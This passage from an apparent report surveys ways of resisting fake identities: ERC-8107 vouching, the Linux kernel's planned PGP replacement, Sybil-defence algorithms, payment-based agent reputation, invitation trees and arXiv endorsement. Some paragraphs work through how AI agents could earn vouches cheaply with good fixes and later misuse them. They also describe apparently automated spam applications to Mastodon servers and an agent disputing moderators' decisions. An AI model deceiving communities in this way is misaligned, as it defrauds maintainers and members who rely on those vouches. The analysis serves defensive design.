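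The vouches concern judgement and reliability, and ownership of the name establishes identity. The vouches therefore supply some of the information that a PGP signature leaves out. But "generally trustworthy" is an opinion, and the record does not include what the voucher examined, whereas a PGP signer makes a definite claim that can turn out to be false.

An application can restrict who takes part by setting up a gate, which specifies a gatekeeper, a minimum level of trust and a maximum chain length (five steps by default, ten at most). Software outside the blockchain finds a chain of vouches from the gatekeeper to the newcomer. The registry then checks only that chain, link by link, and rejects it if any vouch is below the minimum or, by default, has expired. Bryan chose this design because searching a whole network on a blockchain is expensive and attackers could raise the cost by adding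 links, while the cost of checking a given chain is predictable.

The registry never adds up partial trust. Suppose Ana is the gatekeeper and rates Carla, Dev and Ed as Marginal, and all three vouch for Gus. If Ana's gate requires Full trust, each of the three chains fails at its first link and Gus stays out. If it requires only Marginal trust, which is the default, a vouch from Carla alone is enough. The registry has no equivalent of PGP's rule that several marginally trusted introducers together count as one fully trusted introducer. An application could check several chains and apply its own rule to the results, but Bryan leaves that outside the standard.

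The loss is greater in a large network. Suppose the gatekeeper vouches for ten agents, each of those vouches for ten more, and so on without overlap. With a limit of five steps, 11,110 agents are close enough to the gatekeeper to admit a newcomer on their own. If one in a thousand is careless or open to bribery, an attacker can get in through any one of about 11 agents. If the rule required three separate vouches, the attacker would need three such agents to vouch for the same newcomer.

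ERC-8107 also merges the two judgements that PGP keeps separate. In the PGP example, Hana's key failed because Ana had never rated Fay as an introducer. Under ERC-8107, if Ana vouches fully for Ben, Ben for Fay and Fay for Hana, Hana gets in because Ben's opinion of Fay replaces Ana's. This is an advantage because Ana doesn't have to rate everyone herself, which few PGP users did, but it removes the step that stopped Mallory. The ratings are also public, while PGP users could keep a low opinion of a friend's carefulness private.

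Bryan regards fake identities as the main threat to webs of trust and offers "required anchors" as a defence. A gate can require the chain to pass through at least one well-established party, such as an auditor. This helps less when longer chains are allowed. If the limit is two steps, the anchor itself has to vouch for the newcomer. If the limit is five, the chain can run from the anchor through three other agents to the newcomer. The anchor must have vouched for the first of these agents, but it may never have heard of the other two or the newcomer.

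The other safeguard is a denouncement that binds only the party making it. If Ana denounces Hana, no chain that starts from Ana may end at Hana or pass through her. Other gatekeepers can still admit her. PGP has no exact counterpart. A PGP user can refuse to count someone's signatures, but that person's key can still become valid through other people's signatures.

ENS names can change hands, and a new owner inherits the vouches given to the old one. Bryan recommends that vouches for sensitive uses expire within 90 days. This limits how long a buyer can use a purchased reputation, but it requires everyone who vouches to sign again several times a year. PGP's history gives little reason to expect people to do this willingly, though agents may do it more readily. Bryan cites PGP's 25 years of deployment as evidence for the model, but the 2009 measurements support only the weaker claim that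 it worked for the small minority who kept signing.

### The kernel's planned replacement

The Linux Foundation, which supports the kernel's development, is working on a successor to the PGP web of trust meant for people. In October 2024 its chief executive, Jim Zemlin, asked members for a way to let developers prove that they are real people with real relationships, without a central identity database. The xz backdoor prompted the request. The attacker had used a fictitious identity and taken two years to become a maintainer.

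LF Decentralized Trust names two problems with the kernel's current system. The system needs a public record of who has signed whose key, although people may have good reasons to keep some relationships private. It also depends on manual work, such as Ryabitsev's maintenance of the keys, which is hard to justify for hundreds of smaller projects.

In the new design, two developers who know each other exchange relationship credentials, signed statements that they keep on their own devices. Each developer has a permanent identifier that is separate from any key, so they can replace a lost key without collecting all the signatures again. The project then issues each developer a membership credential, which can also serve as proof of personhood if the project issues only one per person. A kernel developer could show this credential to another project, whose members would not have to trace a chain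 of signatures back to someone they know.

That last step changes the system more than the new cryptography does. It moves the decision about whom to believe from each user, as in PGP, to the project, and outsiders accept or reject the project's decision as a whole. This is much easier to use, but a mistake by the project affects everyone who relies on it. Keeping relationships private also prevents outsiders from studying the network as Ulrich and colleagues studied PGP's.

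Accounts of the project's progress vary. LF Decentralized Trust's *LF Member Summit 2026* (2026) describes the replacement of the kernel's web of trust as under way in its programme for a February 2026 session, and lists the kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman among the speakers. Project members showed their tools at a workshop for kernel maintainers the same week, according to ASML (2026), a Harvard laboratory that took part in the summit. Affinidi, a company building much of the software, has described the kernel version, Linux ID, as still being explored.

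The developers aimed to have a version ready for the kernel's maintainers to review in Prague on 8 October. At a conference there the day before, Reed, Gore and Montgomery (2026), in *Cryptographic Proofs of Personhood*, offered a full demonstration and called the system ready for the kernel to adopt. In their abstract, they still write that the kernel uses the PGP web of trust "today". In October 2026, then, the replacement was working software that had been proposed but not yet adopted, and admission still required two signatures on a PGP key.

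An early test suggests the new credentials are at least easy to exchange. At a one-day event in February, 200 people used an app to form more than 650 connections with each other, or about 6.5 each. By comparison, keys in PGP's main set averaged 9.3 signatures after more than a decade. But a connection made in a few seconds may show little more than that two people were in the same room.

Reed and colleagues introduce their proposal by asking how a project can be confident that a contributor is not a malicious adversary. Proof of personhood would hinder an attacker who runs several fake developer identities, but a patient attacker who shows up in person, makes friends and does two years of good work would qualify for membership like anyone else. Affinidi makes much the same criticism of PGP, that an attacker only has to become someone the community trusts, but the criticism applies equally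 to the system Affinidi is building.

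## Graph algorithms that limit fake identities

If a newcomer needs only one chain of vouches, as under ERC-8107, one participant who vouches carelessly can let in any number of fake identities. Since the late 1990s, researchers have worked on algorithms that use the whole network of vouches to limit how many fakes get in.

### Why one party can pose as many

Most open networks cannot keep out every fake identity. John Douceur proved in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that without a central authority to certify identities, one party can always pose as several, except under conditions that no large network meets.

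Douceur considers members who know one another only through messages. A member can test newcomers itself or accept those vouched for by identities it has already accepted. A test must require something that one party cannot do twice at once, such as solving a puzzle that occupies a whole computer for a minute. The weakest honest computer must be able to pass, so an attacker with fifty times its power can pass as fifty identities. The member also has to test everyone at the same time. Otherwise, an attacker can reuse the same computer to pass any number of tests in turn, each under a different name.

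Vouching gives attackers more ways to create fake identities. Suppose members accept anyone who has three vouches from accepted identities. Three colluding attackers can join under their own names and then vouch for as many fakes as they like. One attacker with three times the weakest member's computing power can pass the tests as three identities and then do the same. If honest members run their tests at different times, even an attacker with the weakest computer can show a different identity to each group of three members. In a network of 300 honest members, that attacker can collect enough vouches for 100 identities.

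Douceur warned, with PGP in mind, that a Sybil attack at the start can undermine the whole chain of vouchers. PGP users partly avoid this problem by meeting in person, because Douceur's proof concerns parties who have no physical knowledge of one another. Agents cannot meet in person to sign keys, so the proof applies better to them than to people.

The paper also warns about authorities that a system relies on without acknowledging them. If a network tells its members apart by internet address, it depends on the organisation that allocates addresses, and a change in allocation can break its security. Similarly, a project that counts GitHub accounts depends on GitHub's sign-up checks.

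### Counting honest vouches instead of identities

Douceur's result still allows a weaker aim, which is to admit only a few fakes. Nearly all later designs rely on the same observation to pursue it. An attacker can create any number of fake identities that vouch for each other, but they stay cut off until an honest member vouches for one of them. A vouch from an honest member for an identity that an attacker controls is called an attack edge. If the number of fakes admitted depends only on the number of attack edges, the attacker gains nothing by creating more fakes.

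*Attack Resistant Trust Metrics* (Levien, 2004) argues that requiring only one chain of vouches does not limit the number of fakes an attacker can add, and that requiring several independent chains helps less than one might expect. Suppose the least-supported member was admitted on three vouches. An attacker who takes over those three vouchers' accounts can vouch for any number of fakes, and a rule that judges each newcomer separately would admit them all. Levien concluded that the rule has to evaluate all members together, so that admitting one newcomer leaves less room for others.

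### Advogato's capacities

Levien put this into practice on Advogato, a website for free-software developers that opened in November 1999. Its method grew out of Levien and Aiken (1998), in *Attack-resistant trust metrics for public key certification*. Members certified one another as Apprentice, Journeyer or Master, and an algorithm decided who counted as a member of the community and could post articles. It ran once for each of the three levels, as follows:

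1. The site's operator names the seeds, members trusted from the outset.
2. Every member receives a capacity that falls with distance from the seed. Ruderman (2004), in *A comparison of two trust metrics*, gives Advogato's values as 800 for the seed, 200 for members one or two steps away and 50 at three steps, with lower values further out.
3. The software sends units of trust from the seed along the vouches. No member may receive more units than its capacity. Each admitted member keeps one unit and can pass on the rest.
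4. The software looks for the routing that delivers the most units, known as the maximum flow, and admits every member who has kept one.

Suppose an attacker deceives two members with capacity 4 each. Each keeps one unit for itself and can pass on at most 3, so at most 6 bad accounts get in, whether the attacker has created ten or ten million. In general, if the deceived members have capacities *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on, the number of bad accounts cannot exceed

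(*c*₁ − 1) + (*c*₂ − 1) + …

because every unit that reaches a bad account has to pass through a deceived member first.

The limit on how many fakes a deceived member can let in is low at the edge of the network and high near the centre. A member with capacity 200 could let in 199. Ruderman saw little reason to think that members nearer the seed are correspondingly harder to fool. The limit also keeps out honest newcomers if the only members who vouch for them have run out of units.

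Levien reported more than 1,000 active members and very little spam or trolling, and called this strong anecdotal evidence. Ruderman found a gap in the proof, though. Capacity depends on distance from the seed, which an attacker can shorten during the attack. In Ruderman's example, the attacker deceives one member with capacity 400 and 400 remote members with capacity 1 each. The first member vouches for one of the attacker's accounts, and that account vouches for the 400. This brings them close to the seed and raises their capacity to 25 each. The formula's ceiling on bad accounts then rises from 399 to 9,999.

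A reader objected that the proof holds if deceived members vouch only for the attacker's accounts. Ruderman replied in the comments under *The Advogato trust metric is not attack-resistant* that the attack still works under that condition, with at most four times the effort. The figure of 9,999 is still an upper limit, because the well-placed member can pass on only 399 units. The other 9,600 would have to reach the deceived members through other people's vouches, and members that far from the seed have few units to spare.

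Advogato also had a more ordinary weakness, which was that its users sometimes gave undeserved certifications. A fake account called "rms" claimed to belong to Richard Stallman, the leader of the free-software movement. By December 2004 it had 288 certifications as a Master, the fourth-highest total on the site. One member certified it while fairly sure that it was not Stallman, reasoning that Stallman deserved the credit anyway. Ruderman also describes social pressure to give friends a higher level than they had earned. The flow calculation does not check whether a vouch is accurate, so it treated "rms" as a Master.

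### Seeds and points of view

EigenTrust, a reputation algorithm published in 2003 for file-sharing networks, gives each member a score instead of accepting or rejecting them as Advogato does. Traupman notes that it applies the method of PageRank, Google's original way of ranking web pages. A member's score is the probability that a random walk ends at that member. The walk starts at a seed, follows vouches at random and stops with a fixed probability at each step.

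Ruderman proved a limit for PageRank that does not depend on the number of fakes. If the walker stops with probability *p* at each step and never starts at a fake, the fakes' combined score is at most (1/*p* − 1) times the score that the deceived members had before the attack. PageRank's usual value for *p* is 0.15, which makes the multiple about 5.7. Deceived members who together held 1% of the total score could therefore give the fakes at most about 5.7%.

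The condition about where the walk starts is essential because, if every account is equally likely to be the starting point, an attacker who owns 9,000 of 10,000 accounts receives 90% of the starts without deceiving anybody. *Using Trust in Open Networks*, from the handbook for the decentralised social network Scuttlebutt, likewise credits the seeds in EigenTrust and Advogato with making it possible to detect rings of accounts that promote one another.

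*Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005) showed that this problem extends beyond the two designs to every symmetric reputation rule. A rule is symmetric if it scores members only by the pattern of links, so that swapping their names would leave the score at each position in the network unchanged. Ruderman's paper gives a short explanation of why no such rule resists fake identities. An attacker creates one fake for every real member and copies all the vouches among them. The copy has exactly the same pattern of links as the original, so a symmetric rule has to give the fake twin of the most respected member the same score as the real one.

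Rules that start from one member's viewpoint, or from a seed, can avoid this result because the attacker cannot copy the starting point. Cheng and Friedman give conditions under which rules based on paths and flows succeed, and Stannat, Ileri and colleagues later proposed stronger conditions. *MeritRank* (Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse, 2022) limits the benefit that fake identities bring but does not try to remove it. *TrustChain Trust*, a draft specification from March 2026, still relies on seeds, giving them a fixed score of 1.0 and calculating trust by network flow from them.

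Somebody has to choose the seed, which brings back a little of the central authority that Douceur thought necessary. This is a small concession for a code project, because the maintainers already decide which contributions to accept.

A personal viewpoint is not sufficient for admission, however, because ERC-8107's chains also start from a gatekeeper and a single corrupted agent still defeats them. In *SybilLimit* (2008), Yu, Gibbons and colleagues make a similar criticism of several defences for reputation systems, which allow every fake identity to obtain the same rating as its creator. This may not matter to a buyer comparing sellers, but it will matter to a project that has to review each account's submissions.

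### Random walks in networks of acquaintances

*SybilGuard* (Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2006) and its successor, SybilLimit, have no common seed. Each member judges newcomers from its own position in a network of people who know one another. Both protocols assume that the network of honest members is fast mixing, which means it is so well connected that a random walk's probability of being in any part soon stops depending on where the walk began. If only a few attack edges join a fake community to this network, they form a bottleneck that random walks seldom cross.

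In SybilGuard, a walk that reaches a member by a given link always leaves by the same link, which the member's software has picked at random. Every member sends out a route of fixed length under these rules and registers its key with the members along it. An existing member judges a newcomer by checking whether their routes cross and whether the member at the crossing has the newcomer's key on record.

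Two honest routes usually cross, for the same reason that two people in a fairly small group often share a birthday. Two random samples of 2,000 from a network of a million have at least one member in common about 98% of the time. Routes have to be somewhat longer than 2,000 steps to cross as often, because neighbouring steps are related and therefore less random.

A fake's route can reach the honest members only by crossing an attack edge. Since the exits are fixed, all routes that cross the same attack edge in the same direction then follow the same path, differing only in how many steps they have left. With a route length of 2,000, there are therefore fewer than 2,000 distinct routes per attack edge, and only one key can be registered per route.

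SybilLimit replaces the long route with many short ones, which are less likely to stray across an attack edge. Yu, Gibbons and colleagues compared the two on an artificial network with a million honest members:

| | SybilGuard | SybilLimit |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes accepted per attack edge | about 2,000 | about 10 |
| Attack edges beyond which the limit fails | about 15,000 | about 100,000 |
| Attack edges needed for fakes to outnumber honest members | 500 | nearly 100,000 |

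They also proved that no method based on mixing can do much better, since some fakes per attack edge always get through. They tested the assumption on data from the social network Friendster, the blogging site LiveJournal and DBLP, a database of computer science publications. Walks in these networks, the largest of which had nearly a million members, mixed well within 10 to 20 steps.

### SybilRank at Tuenti

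A company that runs a social network can see the whole network, so members don't need to exchange routes. Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues designed SybilRank for this situation and tested it at Tuenti, then Spain's largest social network, with 11 million users (*Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services*, 2012).

SybilRank starts by dividing a fixed amount of trust among accounts that staff know to be real. In each round, every account passes its trust to its friends in equal shares. The calculation stops after a number of rounds that grows with the logarithm of the network's size, before much trust has leaked across the attack edges, which link real accounts to fake ones. SybilRank then divides each account's trust by its number of friends, because accounts with more friends collect more trust, and ranks the accounts by the result. Human inspectors check the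 accounts from the bottom of the list.

Tuenti had been relying on user reports to find abusive accounts. It received about 12,000 reports a day, had 14 employees to review them, and found that only about 5% of the accounts they inspected were fake. Of the 200,000 accounts that SybilRank ranked lowest, about 90% warranted suspension, as did almost all of the lowest 50,000.

Boshmaf (2016) reports that in a later trial at Tuenti, a rival system, Íntegro, achieved up to ten times SybilRank's precision. Precision can't exceed 100%, so where the gain was tenfold, at most one in ten of the accounts SybilRank picked out was fake. Íntegro first predicts which real users are likely to accept requests from fakes, and lets less trust flow through them. A code project could similarly give less weight to vouches from members who vouch for nearly everyone who asks.

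Admission decisions concern new accounts, but SybilRank sorts accounts that have already joined and made friends. *Friend or Faux* (2020) describes SybilEdge, a method for detecting fake accounts. Facebook data suggest that it works on new users who have sent only a few friend requests. It uses information about who receives a newcomer's requests and how they respond, because people respond differently to fakes and real users. Given one new fake and one new real user, SybilEdge rated the fake as more suspicious over 90% of the time.

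### Whether fakes stand apart

All these methods depend on honest members forming a dense region with few links to the fakes. Viswanath and colleagues (2010) compared several of them and concluded that all of them work by detecting communities. Each one in effect ranks members by how closely they connect to a trusted starting point, then accepts those above a cutoff. Fakes rank low, but so do honest members of a different community.

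Suppose a project's thousand regular contributors have ten links to a thousand honest developers in Brazil and another ten to a thousand fakes. The two groups look the same from the regulars' side, so a cut-off will exclude both or admit both, depending on how strict it is. Many open-source projects have honest groups with few links to the regulars, and the scattered keys in PGP's network suggest that a strict rule would turn away many genuine people.

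In *SoK* (2013), a survey of the field, Alvisi, Clement and colleagues start from the mathematics of random walks and also arrive at community detection. Cao and colleagues address the problem by placing seeds in every honest community, which SybilRank can do without extra computation. But somebody must know which communities are honest and notice when a new one appears.

In *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild*, Yang, Wilson and colleagues (2014) studied a sample of 660,000 fake accounts on Renren, a large Chinese social network, using data that the company supplied. The fakes did not form tight-knit communities, so a method that looks for clusters of fakes would have missed most of them. Cao and colleagues reply that SybilRank needs only a shortage of links between fakes and real users, and is not very sensitive to how the fakes connect among themselves. They are correct about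 the algorithm, but if fakes have few links to one another, most of their links must be to real users.

In a 2011 experiment on Facebook, Boshmaf and colleagues ran automated accounts that sent friend requests, and many real users accepted them. Facebook's automated defences caught only 20% of the accounts, almost all of them after users had complained. *Íntegro* concludes that a fake account can use simple social engineering to befriend so many real users that the assumption behind graph-based detection no longer holds. Cao and colleagues acknowledged such studies but cited another in which most of the fakes' connections were with other fakes. They designed SybilRank for attackers who spend little on each account, and suggested running it only on stronger relationships.

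Accepting a friend request is a poor substitute for vouching, since it takes no effort and commits the person to nothing. A maintainer who vouches for a newcomer under their own name will usually take more care. But the "rms" account shows the risk of relying on this too heavily, because its 288 certifications came from software developers on a site built to measure trust.

### If agents can earn vouches cheaply

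A limit of ten fakes per attack edge still holds however many attack edges there are, up to a point, but the amount an attacker must spend on each fake changes. If an attacker spends *c* to get a vouch from an honest member, and that vouch lets in *k* fakes, the attacker spends *c*/*k* per fake.

For a human attacker, *c* may be months of work. One person can keep up only a few such efforts at a time, while an operator can run hundreds of agents in parallel. Suppose an agent can earn a maintainer's vouch with a series of sound fixes that cost 50 dollars in model fees. At ten fakes per vouch, each fake costs 5 dollars. To match a project's 1,000 honest members with as many fakes, the operator needs 100 vouches, which cost 5,000 dollars.

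The 50-dollar figure is invented, but the rest of the scenario is plausible. AI tools already produce fixes that maintainers want, as SwiftTerm and curl found, and Wasser's maintainers had heard of agents building reputations for later misuse. The project would get real fixes in return. The vouches would be reasonable when the maintainers made them, so advice to vouch more carefully would not help much.

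A community can limit attack edges by rationing vouches. If each of 1,000 members may vouch for two newcomers a year, at most 2,000 new attack edges can form each year, even if every member is deceived every time. The same ration slows the admission of honest newcomers. Counting by operator rather than by agent also helps, if the community can tell which agents share an operator. The community could also build the network from something that is as hard for an agent to provide as for a person. Two designs from 2026 use payments for this.

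### Anduin and the price of a good rating

AI agents have begun to buy services such as data or computing from one another, usually for about a cent at a time. In *Anduin* (2026), Ramji, Zeng and colleagues at Circle, a company that issues a digital dollar, ask how a buying agent can choose a seller it has never used. They collected 66.1 million payments, worth $6.1 million in total, made over 157 days through x402, a protocol that lets software pay for a web request.

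Anduin rates a seller from one buyer's viewpoint. It starts with the sellers that the buyer already pays, finds their other customers, and traces those customers' payments to other sellers. Each link has a capacity equal to the amount paid. A new seller's rating is the amount that can flow to it along these paths.

Suppose a buyer has paid a familiar seller $4. Another customer has paid $8 to that seller and $8 to a new one, and a third customer has paid $1 to each. The plain maximum flow from the buyer to the new seller is 4, because all of it must pass through the buyer's $4 link to the familiar seller. This rule gives many sellers the same rating, so the preferred version multiplies the buyer's link by the number of customers the two sellers share. Here they share two, which raises the new seller's rating to 8.

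An attacker can create any number of fake customers and have them pay the attacker's own seller, since that money only moves between the attacker's accounts. But the fakes count only if they also pay sellers the buyer already uses, and the attacker doesn't get that money back. Ramji and colleagues prove that an attacker who spends *m* dollars this way can reach a rating of at most *m*, however many identities share the spending.

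The ratings were tested on 813 buyers, the only ones in the data who, in the 30 days after the cut-off, paid an established seller that was new to them. Each buyer had about 380 candidate sellers on average. The table compares how often each rule put the seller a buyer chose in first place, and what a simulated attacker would have to spend to reach a given rank with all 813 buyers.

| Rule | Chosen seller ranked first | Cost of first place | Cost of a place in the top 25 |
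|---|---|---|---|
| Number of paying customers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Number of customers shared with the buyer's sellers | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Anduin's preferred version | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

Anduin predicts about as well as the second rule, a standard way of making recommendations, but costs 23 times as much to manipulate. That cost, 8,259 dollars, is 20% of what the 813 buyers spent in the 90 days the ratings cover. It is only about 10 dollars per buyer because the market is small. An attacker who targets selected buyers pays much less. Winning over the largest buyer, who spent 12,612 dollars, costs 291 dollars.

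The proof also assumes that the attacker controls none of the sellers the buyer already uses, and that no honest customer has ever paid the attacker's seller. A seller that gives good service for a year and then turns dishonest violates both assumptions. New sellers have no rating until a customer tries them, so they struggle to get a first chance.

Counting the days on which a buyer and seller have dealt with each other may suit a digital commons better than counting the dollars they exchanged. When Ramji and colleagues made this change, the share of correct first places rose to 25.5%. An attacker cannot buy past days, but a patient operator could let many agents accumulate them at the same time.

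### AgentValve and the size of a loss

Anduin makes a false reputation expensive, while *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) limits how much money an agent can take by using one. Each agent extends a finite amount of trust to others, measured in money. A payment goes through only if unused trust along paths from buyer to seller covers the full amount. The system reserves that trust until the payment is resolved, so no other payment can use it. The trust becomes available again if the buyer is satisfied and is permanently lost otherwise.

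Suppose two honest agents have each extended 10 dollars of trust to an attacker. Honest agents can then have at most 20 dollars at risk at any one time. The attacker can create fake identities and declare 1,000 dollars of trust between them, but all payments from honest agents still have to cross the two links from honest agents to the attacker. In simulations with up to 10,000 fake identities, the amount at risk stayed at this limit. Under two rules based on global scores, it grew in proportion to the number of fakes.

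The network starts from trusted roots, which correspond to Advogato's seeds. A new seller can buy its first trust from a root for an equal fee, so a fake with 5 dollars of trust costs 5 dollars. After that, any seller, including an attacker, can earn trust from satisfied buyers. A seller that completes ten honest sales of 10 dollars to one buyer gains 100 dollars of direct trust, enough to take a 100-dollar payment and deliver nothing. Zhang and colleagues state that the limit describes the risk at one moment, not the total loss over time. If buyers fail to notice a fraud before the feedback deadline, the system restores the trust and the seller can repeat the fraud.

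Dishonest buyers' complaints also destroy trust between honest agents along the path. The design limits this damage by capping path length. If paths have at most ten steps, each dollar that attackers have paid to honest agents can destroy at most nine dollars of trust.

Limiting trust to short paths also blocks honest trade, however. By October 2026 agent registries held more than 550,000 identities, but the trust network that Zhang and colleagues built from six months of Ethereum payments had only 1,055 members and 1,628 links. With paths of at most two steps and one path per payment, 13% of test payments went through. Allowing up to ten steps and eight paths raised this to 50%, and 44% would have failed under any limits because the network could not carry them. In an artificial network of 8,192 agents with six outgoing links each, 99% went through with limits of eight steps and two paths.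 Sparse connections also hampered PGP, and would probably hamper a young network of agents.

A code project could adapt the reservation by giving each maintainer a fixed number of review slots. A newcomer's open pull requests would occupy slots belonging to whoever vouched for it, and the voucher would permanently lose a slot for each useless request. Vouchers would then share the consequences of poor work, and creating more fake identities would not get anyone more reviews. This would do much less against sabotage, because the harm from a malicious patch can go beyond a lost slot or payment.

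## Invitation trees and endorsement by established members

Advogato and SybilRank use a whole network of vouches. Many communities keep a simpler record of the one member who invited each account. These records form an invitation tree, with the founders at the top and each newcomer below the member who invited them. If an account misbehaves, moderators can follow the tree upward to see who invited it, and downward to find every account it has brought in. They can then remove the account along with its whole branch.

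An invitation tree is no stricter about whom it admits than ERC-8107's single chain of vouches, but it makes responsibility clearer afterwards because each newcomer has only one inviter to ask. If five members vouched for a newcomer, each could assume that the other four had done the checking.

### Lobsters

Lobsters, a discussion site about computing, has used an invitation tree for years. According to *Lobste.rs*, a comparison of the site with its larger rival Hacker News, a newcomer needs an invitation from an existing member, and a new account cannot invite anyone for its first 70 days. The tree and the log of moderators' decisions are public, and each profile names the member's inviter. The site's founder, joshua stein (2023), wrote that Lobsters had not grown into what he hoped but that he was proud of the invitation tree. Bluesky, a social network then in private testing, was using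 a similar system.

Users report that inviters can lose their own membership if the people they invite cause trouble. In one case, a user exploited a flaw in the site to collect members' personal data and threatened to publish it. The moderator looked up the inviter, found that their account had only ever promoted an AI security scanner, and suspected that the inviter was the user's employer. Several bans followed, covering users and web domains.

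The tree works the same way whether a new account belongs to a person or an agent. If operators invite their own agents, it also provides a rough form of operator binding, since the public record shows which member answers for which agent. That link weakens once agents can send invitations, because the nearest person may be several steps up the tree.

### Application forms that a machine can fill in

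Communities that don't want to depend on members' acquaintances often ask strangers to write something about themselves. *The future of forums is lies I guess* (Kingsbury, 2025) describes how this stopped working on a small server in Mastodon, a network of independently run social media sites. The server has about 600 members, all from the queer leather community, and applicants write a sentence or two about their connection to that community. Before that, only a handful of spam accounts had got through in almost six years.

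Then someone applied under the name "mrfr". The application mentioned plausible interests and the community's emphasis on consent. Kingsbury thought the wording sounded slightly machine-made, but some real applicants write like that, so he approved it. A few hours later the account posted an advertisement for market research on graphene batteries. Accounts with the same name had applied to other servers, including one with only seven users, using text adapted to each.

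Kingsbury never confirmed who was behind the accounts. He inferred that the campaign was automated because researching and writing to each of these small servers would have taken a human spammer more work than the advertising was worth. If he is right, the form had worked because a convincing application took effort, as a code contribution once did.

This campaign was easy to recognise because the accounts shared a name and linked to the same website. Kingsbury expected later ones to avoid such mistakes, and would not have been surprised to see bots dispute moderators' decisions by email. An agent did so at toot.wales the following year. Moderators cannot solve the problem by reading applications more suspiciously, because they would also turn away more real people.

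Kingsbury considered admitting only people who had met a moderator in person, or waiting for a cryptographic web of trust. He had tried to promote PGP key-signing at school, without much success. He also objected that both methods would shut out some of the people who most need such a community, including those who are closeted, isolated or at risk from the state.

### How fast one bad admission spreads

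An invitation system replaces the form with a member's judgement, but it also gives each newcomer the power to admit others. Suppose every account may invite two others each month, and a bad account invites only bad accounts. The total then triples every month, so one bad admission becomes 3⁶ = 729 accounts in six months. Limits on inviting change this a great deal:

| Rule | Bad accounts after 6 months | After 12 months |
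|---|---|---|
| Two invitations a month | 729 | 531,441 |
| Two invitations in total | 127 | 8,191 |
| Two a month, after a three-month wait | 13 | 309 |
| Two in total, after a three-month wait | 7 | 31 |
| Two a month, shared by the whole branch | 13 | 25 |

The three-month wait approximates Lobsters' 70-day wait, rounded up to the next monthly round of invitations. Under that rule, only accounts that existed three months earlier can invite, so the total in month *t* is *N*(*t*) = *N*(*t* − 1) + 2*N*(*t* − 3). In the last row, everyone in the branch draws on the first account's allowance, so the branch grows by two accounts a month however many members it has. Advogato's capacities have a similar effect. The drawback is that an honest member's friends would also have to share one allowance.

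Branch removal is less effective if moderators don't trace invitations back from the account they catch. Of the 729 accounts in the first row, 486 joined in the last month and have invited nobody. If moderators catch one of the 729 at random and remove it with everything below it, they remove five accounts on average. If they remove the inviter's branch instead, the average is 33. To remove all 729, they have to trace the invitations back to the first bad account and recognise it as the first.

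Climbing too far up the tree also does harm. The member who invited the first bad account may be honest, and may have invited nine good people who have since invited others. An attacker can exploit this by inviting real strangers along with the fakes, so that removing the branch punishes people who did nothing wrong. Moderators then have to judge the accounts one by one, which the tree was supposed to make unnecessary.

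A waiting period gives moderators time to catch a bad account before it can invite anyone. Suppose they catch 30% of the remaining bad accounts each month, and each account may send two invitations in total. With a three-month wait, 34% of bad accounts last long enough to send their invitations, so each bad account brings in 0.69 more on average, and the branch dies out after about three accounts in all. With a one-month wait, 70% last long enough, each brings in 1.4 more on average, and the branch keeps growing. The three-month wait also fails if moderators catch less than about 21% a month, which could easily happen if an agent does only useful work until it can invite.

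### What the inviter stands to lose

Moderators can also try to prevent bad invitations by penalising the inviter. If a newcomer turns out badly with probability *p*, moderators penalise the inviter in a fraction *d* of such cases, and the inviter loses *L* when penalised, the expected loss from inviting is *p* × *d* × *L*. A self-interested member invites someone only if the benefit to the member exceeds this loss.

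Suppose an invitation is worth 1 to the inviter, and moderators penalise the inviter for half of the bad invitations. The community gains 5 from a good newcomer and loses 20 from a bad one, so it should admit anyone whose chance of turning out bad is below 20%. A penalty of 10 gives inviters the same threshold. With a penalty of 2, they lose nothing on average by inviting someone who is certain to spam. With a penalty of 50, they invite only people whose risk is below 4%, and turn away a stranger with a 10% risk even though the community would gain 2.5 on average from admitting them. Harsh penalties therefore tend to limit the community to friends of friends.

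Nobody can measure these quantities in practice, but a community can choose whether to punish a member for the first bad invitee or only after several. Suppose each person a careful member invites has a 5% chance of turning out badly, and each person a careless member invites has a 40% chance. After ten invitations each, a rule that punishes one bad invitee would punish the careless member 99% of the time, but also the careful one 40% of the time. A rule that requires three bad invitees would punish the careless member 83% of the time and the careful one about 1% of the time.

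Tildes, another invitation-based discussion site, leans towards the second rule. In *A building block for the trust system*, a member explains that people who persistently invite troublemakers can lose the right to invite, or even their accounts. The member says knowing this made them cautious about whom to invite.

Inviters also need to know how their invitees behave. In March 2026, a Lobsters user asked for a page showing the latest posts by the people one has invited. The request, *Comments of people you've invited* (2026), points out that members with some responsibility for their invitees cannot easily tell whether they are choosing well. Discourse, a widely used forum program, records the inviter on the newcomer's page but also rewards quantity by awarding badges for successful invitations.

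The penalty of a ban cannot exceed what the inviter's account is worth to its owner. That may be a lot for someone with ten years of posts under their own name, but an operator with a hundred agent accounts loses only 1% of them with each ban. Someone who sells invitations may include the cost of a replacement account in the price. Communities that want a larger penalty can require a deposit.

### arXiv's endorsement rule

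The largest working system of this kind is at arXiv, the server where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists share papers before peer review. By mid-2026 it received an average of 24,000 submissions a month and employed nearly 30 people, according to its *Spinout FAQ*. It began in 1991 among researchers who largely knew of one another. In CERN Courier's *At the bend in the curve* (2026), arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, recalls that it relied on reputational risk, because colleagues would notice if someone kept posting bad papers. arXiv still usually accepts papers by established authors with a clean record, and it looks more closely at new authors.

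arXiv requires authors to have an endorsement before they submit their first paper in a subject area. For years, it gave one automatically to most people with an email address from a known university or research institute. On 21 January 2026, arXiv stopped accepting such an address by itself, and first-time authors now generally need an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field. It made the change to curb a rising number of fraudulent submissions, many of them written by AI.

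An exception remains for people who have already published with someone on arXiv. In mathematics, *Math Endorsement* allows automatic endorsement if the author has an institutional address and has claimed a paper that a co-author submitted. The co-author has in effect vouched for the newcomer by sharing credit, which is stronger evidence than a university email account.

An endorser must have written a certain number of papers in the field that are between three months and five years old. A newcomer therefore has to get several papers past the moderators and wait at least three months, slightly longer than at Lobsters, before endorsing anyone. One endorsement is enough to admit an author to a field.

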